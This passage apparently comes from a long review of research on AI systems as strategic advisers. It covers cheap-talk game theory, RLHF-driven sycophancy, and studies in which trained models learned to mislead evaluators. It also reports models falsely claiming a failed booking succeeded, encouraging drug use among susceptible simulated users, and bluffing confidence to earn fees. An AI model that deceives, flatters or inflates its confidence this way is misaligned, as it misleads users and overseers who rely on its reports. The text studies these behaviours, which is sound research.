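Suppose the adviser reports the exact state 90 per cent of the time and sends a random message otherwise. Because a report of 0.20 might be random, the clinician moves it a tenth of the way towards 0.50 and treats at 0.23. If the report is 0.15, she treats at 0.185. For a patient at 0.20, the false report of 0.15 therefore leads to treatment 0.015 away from the true state, while the true report leads to treatment 0.03 away, so the adviser earns more by exaggerating how mild the illness is. The same is true for every patient at 0.25 or below, and for patients at 0.75 or above the adviser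 earns more by exaggerating how severe the illness is. The clinician then discounts extreme reports further, and states at the ends of the scale end up grouped under the same report.

An unbiased adviser can therefore learn to exaggerate because its reader is cautious. In the simulations, the adviser ends up experimenting with only about one message in a thousand, but it experiments a lot early on and can get stuck with the groups it formed then. If the designer reduces the experimentation very slowly, the adviser nearly always escapes these groups and learns to report exactly.

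### Inflation that never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that training has no stable outcome once the adviser's bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, which is 0.025 with 21 states. The equilibria of the Crawford–Sobel model fail because they leave some messages unused. With a bias of 0.10 and a continuous range of states, for example, the best equilibrium has two messages, which lead to treatments of 0.15 and 0.65. The adviser sends an unused message only when experimenting at random, so the message carries no information about the patient and the clinician treats at 0.50. That is the treatment the adviser favours for a patient at 0.40. The adviser eventually discovers this and starts to use the message, and the equilibrium breaks down.

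In the simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser lumps the sickest patients together and reports the others almost exactly, but in a code that keeps changing. For each patient below the cutoff for the sickest group, it learns to send the message that currently stands for someone sicker. The clinician adjusts, and the adviser inflates again. The message that once stood for the mildest patients falls out of use and comes to mean "no news". The adviser then starts sending it for patients near the middle, and later for milder and milder ones, so its meaning drifts down again.

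The reports are dishonest if read literally, but the clinician learns more from them than from the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium, and both sides get higher payoffs. This may be because the adviser changes how it reports more slowly than the clinician adjusts, which gives it something like a partial commitment. As the section on cheap talk showed, a biased adviser would gain if it could commit to exact reports.

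Reducing experimentation slowly during training helps when the adviser and user share aims, but it lowers a biased adviser's payoff. So no single training schedule is best when the designer doesn't know whether the adviser's aims match the user's.

### When the reader has to learn too

The decision-maker had no such advantage in the earlier simulations of *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), where both the adviser and the decision-maker learn by trial and error. The simulations used six states, six messages and eleven possible actions, with 1,000 runs at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. Nearly all runs settled very close to an equilibrium, and the reports became less informative as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pair reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium is babbling,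 in which the reports carry no information.

| | Calvano and colleagues | Condorelli and Furlan |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Always responds optimally to the adviser's current habits | Learns by trial and error |
| Number of states | 21 | 6 |
| Experimentation | Falls to a low level but never stops | Fades to nothing |
| Outcome with shared aims | At least 98% of the attainable surplus | Usually exact reporting |
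| Outcome with a biased adviser | Endless inflation, better for both than the best equilibrium | Settles in the best or second-best equilibrium |

The difference in experimentation probably explains much of the contrast. Once experimentation stops, the reader's response to an unused message no longer changes, and the adviser has no incentive to try that message again.

Condorelli and Furlan found the same pattern with three and nine states and with other loss functions. But when low states were more common than high ones, as on a ward with mostly mild cases, the reader sometimes did worse than if she had ignored the adviser. They have no convincing explanation for this.

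Simulations like these can isolate the effect of a reward, because the researcher knows the true state, the bias and the training history. They can't show that a person would keep up with a code that changes every week. Calvano and colleagues show that their theoretical results still hold if the reader learns faster than the adviser, and they conjecture that a slower reader would get less information, possibly none. The messages in their simulations are arbitrary labels, while a clinician already knows what "severe" means. When they made it slightly costly to depart from the literal meaning, or made some readers take messages at face value, the adviser settled on the literal vocabulary. Neither study gives the reader a veto.

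### What approval rewards

The Q-learner's reward depended on the treatment the patient received, whereas language models are usually rewarded when people approve of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Other methods train the language model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, so a rejected answer becomes an example of what to avoid.

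If the hospital retrains its system on the clinician's decisions, with +1 for an accepted proposal and −1 for a refused one, the safest proposal for the system is to continue the current treatment, because refusing it would have the same result. A system that proposed this for every patient would earn the highest possible reward, and the clinician would learn nothing from it. For any other proposal, the accuracy of the reward depends on how well she can tell a right proposal from a wrong one.

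People also tend to approve of agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win the comparison. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns this preference into sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another,

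$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\beta\Delta},$$

where *p* is the share of answers that agree before training, *p′* is the share afterwards, Δ is the extra reward for agreeing, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

If a model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time and agreement is rewarded 0.5 more than correction, training raises that share to 40 per cent at β = 2 and 65 per cent at β = 4. If the model agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the share would rise to 7 per cent at β = 4. Training therefore does the most damage on questions where the model was already unsure, which are also the questions where users most need good advice.

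A reward that favours correction on average can still produce sycophancy. Suppose a model agrees with the user 20 per cent of the time before training. Answers that correct the user always earn 1, while answers that agree usually earn 0 but earn 3 one time in ten. Light training (β = 0.5) reduces agreement to 17 per cent, but stronger training on the same reward (β = 2) raises it to 58 per cent, because it strongly favours the few agreeing answers that earn 3. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only the early stages of training, would miss this.

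Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted the models' behavior in every configuration they tried. They also derived a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep training from increasing sycophancy, while changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty does not remove sycophancy the model had before training.

The problem has occurred in a deployed product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI rolled back an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite company reports that attribute such regressions to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

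### Answers that convince without being correct

Sycophancy depends on what the user already believes, but training might also make an adviser better at defending a wrong answer to someone with no prior opinion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models of that period. One answered two-option questions about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices, and the other wrote short programs.

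Wen and colleagues paid 35 people to judge the answers within 3 minutes each, with the passage in front of them, and 10 students to judge the programs within 10 minutes. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgements a good deal:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
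|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of human judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, model of general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In the first row, the evaluators' final judgments were worse than chance. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting quotations and to argue consistently for false answers. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. Training the adviser to win approval had made approval a less reliable filter for someone with a veto.

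Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of the reading-comprehension result to the set-up. The training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, so in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have known the answer. The reward model never saw the story and could only reward arguments that sounded good. When the three researchers reran the original set-up, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

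Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, instead of staying flat or falling. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it can't fully explain the misleading arguments.

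Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, the reading task with the reward from general chat preferences, and did not repeat the human evaluation, but they found similar flaws in the other two. The reward model built from judgements of the reading task was not given the story either, and the training code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues' finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers still stands, but it is doubtful whether ordinary training would produce a model that has this effect. If the adviser cannot find the truth and the rater cannot check it, training can only improve persuasion. A hospital would have the same problem if it trained its system on the approvals of clinicians who had never seen the scans.

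### Feedback from the users themselves

Chandna and colleagues accept that the general risk is real and regard user ratings as a clearer case of it than ratings from paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

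In one task, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating when the assistant admits it. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it ignored the failure or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether New York was a good idea in this weather.

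Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the false claims, but the assistant learned to discourage the booking instead, for example by asking about the weather. A check for false statements would pass such a question. The filter made the reports more honest but not much more informative, because the user still didn't learn that the tool had failed.

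Training can also teach a model to target the people whose approval is easiest to win. In a task modelled on therapy, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. An average honesty score, or a single alignment probability for all users, would be badly wrong for those 2 per cent. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about which annotator will rate it.

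Mixing safety data into training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, and it improved test scores, making the model look safer than it was. The same kinds of behavior emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, Williams and colleagues used no real users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. They designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable, so the study shows what training does with flawed feedback but not how common such feedback is.

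*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how different kinds of misleading language affected decisions in a simulated marketplace where an assistant advises buyers. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) did similar harm to the evaluators' choices. After RLHF, paltering did more harm than before, while vague wording did less. If that holds elsewhere, a developer who trains a model on approval and then tests only for false statements will miss paltering, the behavior that harms users most.

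Some proposed remedies change when or how answers are rated. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulated hindsight, so that feedback reflects an answer's consequences as well as how it looks at first. In the booking task, a traveller who rated the assistant after reaching the airport would not reward a false confirmation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate in training where AI systems supply the ratings, since a model can also learn to earn high ratings from them without doing the task well. Hindsight is harder to get under a veto. If the clinician accepts a proposal, she may later see how the patient did, but if she refuses, she sees only the result of the default. A system trained on her refusals would learn to avoid proposals that might have been right.

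## Controlled tests of language models as advisers

Training on approval can teach a model to mislead, but in everyday use nobody can say exactly what a model knew or stood to gain. An experimenter can control both by telling the model the true state and its payoff from the reader's decision, and can then compare its message with the state. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did this in the cheap-talk game and found that models revealed almost everything they knew. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) offered a model a fee each time a user relied on it, and found that its reports hid much of what the user needed.

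### Eight models in the Crawford–Sobel game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave each model the true state to six decimal places, the reader's payoff, its own payoff and its bias, and asked for one short message. The reader was free to take any action after the advice. The researchers fixed the design before collecting data and ran it on four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3.

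Each model received the same 200 states at five levels of bias (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12) and under three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. Including the follow-up tests, the models produced 39,569 messages. Llama broke the required format in 16 per cent of its messages, so the averages exclude it.

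The models reported the exact state when they had no bias, and the state plus the bias when they had one. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. The table compares the models' messages with the most informative equilibrium, using a mutual information score that runs from 0 to 1. The losses are the model's own.

| Bias | Information, equilibrium | Information, models | Model's loss, equilibrium | Model's loss, median measured |
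|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The models' messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. The score still fell as the bias grew, by about 0.17 for each 0.1 of bias, compared with the 0.30 that theory predicts. Part of the fall may occur because models cannot add their full bias near the top of the scale. For example, adding a bias of 0.12 to a state of 0.95 would exceed the maximum.

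The models gained nothing by exaggerating in this experiment. For a patient at 0.40, a model with a bias of 0.12 reports 0.52, and a reader who has seen many of its reports subtracts 0.12 and treats at 0.40. The model's loss is 0.12², or 0.0144, for every patient it reports this way. If it had reported intervals, as the equilibrium requires, its average loss across all patients would have been 0.0496.

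A reader who took the 0.52 literally would have treated at 0.52, which is what the model's payoff favours. Adding the bias is therefore the model's best strategy with a credulous reader, and the prompts did not say how sophisticated the reader was. The results are weak evidence that the models are disposed to be truthful, because a model that pursues its payoff and expects the reader to believe it would fit them just as well.

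The prompts made almost no difference to informativeness. The 99.5 per cent figure pools all three prompts, so the models must have added the bias even when told that honesty was important. By the definition in the first section, nearly all of these reports are dishonest but informative.

### A scoring error that reversed the result

Measuring how informative messages are requires a way to interpret them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a program that took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to the true states. This works if every message is a bare number. In a follow-up test, the prompt included the number of intervals in the equilibrium, and the messages became more varied. One batch could contain "Interval 7", a range from 0.51 to 0.74 and a plain 0.62. The program read these as 7, 0.51 and 0.62 and put them on the same scale.

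At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact seven-interval partition in 80 per cent of its messages. The program initially gave the model an information score of 0.17 and detected two intervals. The corrected analysis gives a score of 0.54, compared with 0.53 in theory, and detects six intervals.

The method for counting intervals had a separate flaw. It penalized each interval by about 5.3 points, but intervals could explain only about 17 points of variation in total. Seven perfect intervals would add a penalty of 37 points, while two would add about 11 and leave about 4 points unexplained, for a total of about 15. The program therefore never reported more than two intervals, whatever the model did.

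Hasani Balyani and colleagues rescaled the charge and gave each message format its own decoding rule. They also added a check without statistical fitting, which extracts the stated interval from the text and compares it with the theoretical one. A third decoder used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It could not recover the value of a written number and scored almost complete disclosure as near-babbling.

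These errors matter beyond one paper because how informative advice is always depends on whether the reader understands the adviser's habits. A low score can mean that the adviser hid something or that the scoring program could not interpret the adviser's messages, and the only way to tell which is to read them.

### What the models did with a hint

The corrected scores differed sharply between models. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct equilibrium interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. The four models without a reasoning stage almost never stated a correct interval.

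A model could produce such intervals by solving the game or by fitting a familiar formula to whatever number of intervals the prompt supplies. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by asking for two intervals too many. At a bias of 0.12, the prompt asked for four intervals, but only two are possible because the first of four would need a length of −0.47. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated the true partition in 9 to 35 per cent of these messages. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly returned labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the right number does not show that it worked out the equilibrium.

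Following the hint raised the models' own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, and made their messages less informative in 30. None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium without a hint, although they correctly stated both sides' favoured actions in 41 of 45 comprehension questions. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models can be strategically vague but tend not to be. They add that vagueness would not have benefited the models in this test, so the test cannot show how they would behave when vagueness would benefit them.

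### An adviser that earns a fee when chosen

Arghal and colleagues model an AI that says how confident it is and a user who then decides whether to rely on it. The user has a series of tasks, such as feature requests for a piece of software. She can do each one herself, which takes effort and always succeeds, or pay the AI a fee to try. This is close to a veto, because she can refuse the AI's offer and by default she does the work herself.

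Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to her, her own effort costs 4 and the fee is 1. Doing the task herself leaves her with 6. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, handing the task over leaves her with 10*p* − 1 on average, which is more than 6 when *p* is above 0.7. In general, with reward *r*, effort *e* and fee *c*, the threshold is

$$\rho^*=1-\frac{e-c}{r}.$$

The AI knows its chance of success on each task. For simplicity, tasks are either easy, and the AI succeeds 85 per cent of the time, or hard, and it succeeds 15 per cent of the time. Handing over an easy task is worth 7.5 to the user and a hard one 0.5, so a fully informed user would hand over only the easy ones. The AI can report either high or low confidence.

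The human doesn't know whether the AI is able or weak, or whether it is honest or strategic. Most tasks are easy for an able AI and hard for a weak one. An honest AI reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. The AI collects its fee whether or not it succeeds. The human learns whether it succeeded only if she hands over the task, so when she refuses, she also loses a chance to check the AI.

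### Why honest reporting breaks down

Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium among AIs that pursue fees, because an AI can earn a fee by bluffing without damaging its reputation for honesty. Suppose every AI reported truthfully and the user knew it. She would hand over each task that came with a high report and refuse the others. An AI with a hard task could then report high confidence and earn the fee immediately. The task would probably fail, but she believes that high reports come only with easy tasks, which fail 15 per cent of the time whoever attempts them, so she would put the failure down to bad luck.

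Once she expects bluffing, a failure does count against the AI, so the AI has to weigh the fee now against fees later. Suppose there are two rounds, and she thinks the AI has a 75 per cent chance of being honest and is equally likely to be able or weak. An able AI finds 80 per cent of tasks easy and a weak one 20 per cent, so half of all tasks are easy. If strategic AIs always report high confidence, tasks reported with high confidence succeed 71 per cent of the time. This is just above her threshold of 70 per cent, so she hands those tasks over.

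If the task then fails, her estimate of the probability that the AI is honest drops from 0.75 to 0.31. A high report in the next round would then mean only a 51 per cent chance of success, so she refuses. If the task succeeds, she keeps trusting high reports. If the AI instead reports low confidence in the first round, she refuses the task but concludes that the AI is honest, since a strategic AI never sends that report.

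A strategic AI with a hard task therefore chooses between a fee now with a 15 per cent chance of another, and no fee now with a certain one later. If it gives the current round weight δ and the next round 1 − δ, it gains by bluffing when

$$\delta+0.15(1-\delta)>1-\delta,$$

which holds when δ is above about 0.46. An AI that cares more about the future bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It cannot stop completely, because she would then read a failure as bad luck again and bluffing would again be free. Arghal and colleagues also describe users whose trust is high enough to survive one failure, and there a strategic AI bluffs on every hard task however patient it is.

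An AI might also understate its confidence, since a task the user vetoes produces no evidence against it. Arghal and colleagues show that an AI can do this in equilibrium only if the user thinks it is more likely to be strategic than honest. This is because honest AIs always report high confidence on easy tasks, and strategic AIs can reverse the meaning of such a report only if they outnumber the honest ones.

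### What a model did when told its chances

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the AI. The prompt described the model as strategic and able, and gave it the payoffs, the user's beliefs and its true chance of success on the task, either 0.85 or 0.15. With the reward at 1.00, the effort at 0.50 and the fee at 0.10, the threshold was 0.60. The experiment collected about 4,000 answers across 25 combinations of beliefs and four values of δ.

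The model reported high confidence on 98 per cent of the easy tasks and 56 per cent of the hard ones, even though it had information that it would probably fail the hard ones. The table shows how often it bluffed on hard tasks, with the equilibrium rate in brackets.

| The user's trust in the AI | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure | 55% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
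| Lost after a failure | 57% (57%) | 59% (57%) | 53% (57%) | 69% (100%) |
| Too low to rely on the AI | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

The model bluffed more when the present mattered more, as the theory predicts. But it did so even where a failure could not reduce the user's trust, and it usually bluffed less than the equilibrium rate. Its forecasts explain much of this. The prompt required it to forecast the payoff from each report before answering, and when the two totals differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95 per cent of the time. But it forecast a 68 per cent chance that the user would act on a high report in situations where she was certain to. Where it was sure to earn a fee in the next round, it forecast less than half of one. If those forecasts reduced its bluffing, a model that predicted its user's behaviour more accurately would bluff more.

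The bluffing rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, with five versions tested on the same situations giving rates of 56, 62, 71, 83 and 86 per cent. The headline result comes from the version with the lowest rate, which required the model to work out its payoffs first. Every version assigned the model a fee to maximise, and nearly all included the statement that a strategic AI's report need not match the truth. The experiment shows that the model will inflate its confidence when given a reason and permission, but not how often it would do so without them.

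### What inflated confidence costs the user

The harm depends on whether she knows that the AIs inflate their confidence. Suppose the payoffs are still 10, 4 and 1, half the tasks are easy, and every AI is strategic, reporting high confidence on all easy tasks and 56 per cent of hard ones. Without an AI she earns 6 per task, and an honest AI would raise this to 6.75. If she believes the inflated reports, she earns only 5.21, because more than a third of the tasks she hands over are hard. If she knows about the inflation, she works out that a high report means a 60 per cent chance of success, refuses everything and earns 6.

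If she knows the AI's habit, she avoids the 0.79 that she would lose by believing its reports. But she still misses the 0.75 that an honest AI would have added, because she can no longer use a high report to identify easy tasks.

Arghal and colleagues did this calculation for all 100 situations, using the model's measured bluffing rates. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68 per cent of the gains that an honest AI would offer. However well she understood the reports, 71 per cent of that loss would remain, or about 48 per cent of the possible gains. The share that remains rises from 59 per cent when she thinks the AI has a 10 per cent chance of being honest to 95 per cent when she thinks it has a 90 per cent chance.

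A more capable AI reduces the damage but does not remove it. A user who trusts the reports loses 562 per cent of the possible gains if every AI is strategic and weak, so she would be far better off with no AI. She loses 36 per cent if every AI is strategic and able, and she breaks even when about 64 per cent are able. When more than 73 per cent are able, she does better than a user who knows that the AIs are strategic but underestimates them, because that user refuses too many good offers.

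The figure of 68 per cent depends partly on two assumptions. The experiment measured only the first round, and the calculation assumes that a strategic AI always bluffs in the second, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. The calculation also applies the able model's bluffing rate to weak AIs, although that rate fell by 11 percentage points when Arghal and colleagues told the model that it was weak. These assumptions affect the size of the loss more than the distinction between the part she can recover and the part she cannot.

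### The same model on real questions

A model that is told its chance of success does not have to estimate it, which is the hardest part of reporting confidence. Arghal and colleagues therefore gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question twice, once when simply asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and once as a strategic agent in the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

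| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Share of answers that were correct | 73% | 67% |
| Excess of confidence over accuracy | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 0.90 or more | 87% | 74% |

The fourth row matters most to a user who must decide which answers to rely on. The difference in that row halved, so the model's reports separated right answers from wrong ones less well. If the model had added a fixed amount to its confidence, the difference would have stayed the same and the user could have subtracted the amount. More than half of the model's reports in the game were exactly 1.0, although it could use any number with up to three decimal places.

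Part of the rise in overconfidence came from less accurate answers rather than higher stated confidence, and the experiments did not show why accuracy fell. It still fell with a shorter game prompt, with longer answers allowed, and without the instruction to reason first. The finding that the confidence reports became less useful holds whatever the cause, but all these results come from one model and one set of questions.

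### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Reports kept nearly all the information in the Crawford–Sobel game but lost much of it in the confidence game. The two games differ in several ways.

| | Hasani Balyani and colleagues | Arghal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI reports | Any short message, usually a number | High or low, or a number on the mathematics questions |
| What earns the AI its payoff | An action slightly above the reader's ideal | Being chosen, whatever the outcome |
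| Rounds | One | Two, with a reputation to protect |
| What the user can do | Take any action | Accept the AI's offer or do the task herself |
| Models tested | Eight | One |

When an AI can give only two reports, it cannot exaggerate by a constant amount that the user can subtract. A high report for a hard task is the same as one for an easy task. The cheap-talk equilibrium predicts this pooling, and the two-report format forces it on any AI that exaggerates. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's reports also lost information on the mathematics questions, where it could report any number.

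The payoffs probably matter more. An adviser with a bias of 0.12 gains from exaggerating only up to a point, because a credulous reader who went more than 0.12 above the state would overshoot the adviser's preferred outcome. An AI that earns a fee for being chosen can never overshoot, so, reputation aside, the highest report is always at least as good for it as any other. That fits the large number of reports of exactly 1.0. Many commercial assistants that gain from continued use or a purchase are likely to have incentives closer to the fee than to the small fixed bias.

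Reputation did not stop the model from bluffing. Even when the future counted 19 times as much as the present, the model bluffed on more than half of its hard tasks, at least where the user trusted it enough for its report to matter. The user learned about failures only on tasks she accepted, and a single failure is weak evidence of a lie when honest AIs also fail.

The models distorted their messages in both games, but they mostly revealed more than equilibrium theory predicts. When the only equilibrium in the confidence game was to bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72 per cent of them. Similar behavior can therefore look surprisingly truthful in a study that compares models with equilibrium and severely manipulative in one that compares them with honest reporting.

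### Human advisers also reveal more than theory predicts

People do this too. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), Cai and Wang found that people's messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and that readers relied on them more than the theory predicts. In later experiments, many senders added an amount to the true number.

Laboratory games usually require senders to pick a number, and that requirement could itself produce this habit. Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested this with 74 people, mostly students, in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*. The sender saw a hidden number between −100 and 100, and the reader tried to guess it. In half the rounds the sender earned most if the guess was 80 too high, and in the other half if it was 40 too high, which are biases of 0.40 and 0.20 on the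 hospital's scale. Some senders chose a number on a slider, while others typed whatever they liked.

Free text made the messages more informative. The correlation between the hidden number and the reader's guess was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. The table gives the average error of the guesses, calculated from the regression estimates. The equilibrium errors follow from the rules of the game.

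| Sender's bias | Best equilibrium | Slider | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| 80 | 50 | 50 | 47 |

With the smaller bias, readers did better than they would have in the best equilibrium, especially with free text. With the larger bias, the messages still carried information, but readers with numerical messages did no better than if they had always guessed 0, probably because they did not subtract enough for the exaggeration. In those rounds, senders gained most of the benefit of free text. So when senders reveal more than theory predicts, readers benefit only if they correct for the exaggeration, as the scoring program for the language models did and people often do not.

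People may reveal more than equilibrium predicts because they dislike lying or because they expect others to be credulous or truthful. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, had pairs of people in the same role discuss how to play, which showed what they expected the other side to do. In one game, the sender knew whether the state was blue or green. If the reader learned the colour, he would take the action best for him, which in a green state was the worst for the sender. In equilibrium, the messages therefore reveal nothing, and the reader earns 50, compared with 80 if he always knew the colour.

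Senders told the truth more often than this predicts. The large majority of truthful messages were also the sender's best choice, given how the sender expected the reader to respond. People's truthfulness in a separate task with no reader was a poor predictor of what they did in the game. Lafky and colleagues conclude that mistaken expectations about the reader explain the extra information better than a preference for honesty does. The same may be true of the language models, since a self-interested sender would add the bias if it expected the reader to believe its message.

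People can also exaggerate more with practice. Minozzi and Woon (2016, *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*) ran an experiment with two competing senders, whose messages became more exaggerated over time, and communication broke down. The simulated learners of Calvano and colleagues inflated their reports in a similar way. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had each model send its messages one at a time with no feedback from the reader, so their models had no chance to escalate in this way.

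### From games to advice at work

Most tests of honesty give a model no reason to mislead. Hasani Balyani and colleagues mention TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and tests of sycophancy. A good score on such tests may be a poor predictor of how honestly a model gives advice under a conflict of interest, just as people's truthfulness in a task without a reader was a poor predictor of how they played against one.

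Outside the laboratory, conflicts of interest often lie in the details of a case. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a model that advises a company whose chief executive earns a $250,000 bonus if operating income reaches $9.8 million. The forecast is $30,000 short, and ending a research programme would save $75,000 that quarter. Models in this study can mention the bonus openly and present reaching it as a business reason rather than an interest to set aside. Such advice can pass a test for false statements and hidden motives and still serve the executive at the company's expense.

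Users can sometimes get the missing information by asking. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. A user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model. This result is more hopeful than that of the confidence game, where the user could not ask a second question. A shopper can request a comparison of prices, which are hard to distort, whereas no one can directly observe how confident an AI is. Teaching users to ask did not help when the sponsored products were harmful.

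The choice of model and framing also limits how far any single result extends. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight models play repeated games with and without messages between the players. Messages made the choices of two of the models much steadier and had small effects on the other two. In five combinations of model, game and setting, all described to the models as social or team situations, messages made the choices less steady. These are not advice games, and the models are much weaker than current ones. But bluffing rates in the confidence game also varied by 30 points with the wording of the prompt. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could use this sensitivity to make its model's reports more or less honest through system instructions that the user never sees.

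The models' messages in the Crawford–Sobel game and the confidence game went to a program that had learned the adviser's habits or a calculation that applied Bayes' rule, not to a person. Real users respond to stated confidence in less orderly ways. Neither game tested a veto over proposals on a scale, for which the theory makes its most favourable prediction. Battaglini and colleagues tested that arrangement with human advisers. When the advisers' biases were moderate, the legislature's freedom to amend proposals kept outcomes from tilting towards the advisers, and this mattered more than the extra information a veto is supposed to bring out.

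## Experiments on how people use, follow and reject AI recommendations

In the veto game with a default of 0.40, the clinician never has to refuse a proposal, because the adviser avoids the ones she would turn down. If she accepted worse proposals, the adviser would have no reason to avoid them, and if she turned down good proposals as readily as bad ones, the adviser would gain nothing by making good ones. A veto therefore gives an adviser a reason to make good proposals only if the person who holds it accepts good advice more often than bad.

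Experimenters can measure how people use AI advice because they control the advice and know when it is wrong. Their results show whether people respond to AI advice, whether they can tell good advice from bad, and whether they discount advice from an adviser whose goals differ from their own. The adviser in these experiments never learned from people's refusals, so the results cover only the decision-maker's behavior. Most of the experiments also let people choose any action after hearing the advice, which gives them more freedom than a veto does.

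### The option of saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some participants could get an answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model got them wrong almost every time, so following it was nearly always a mistake and declining was a safe default.

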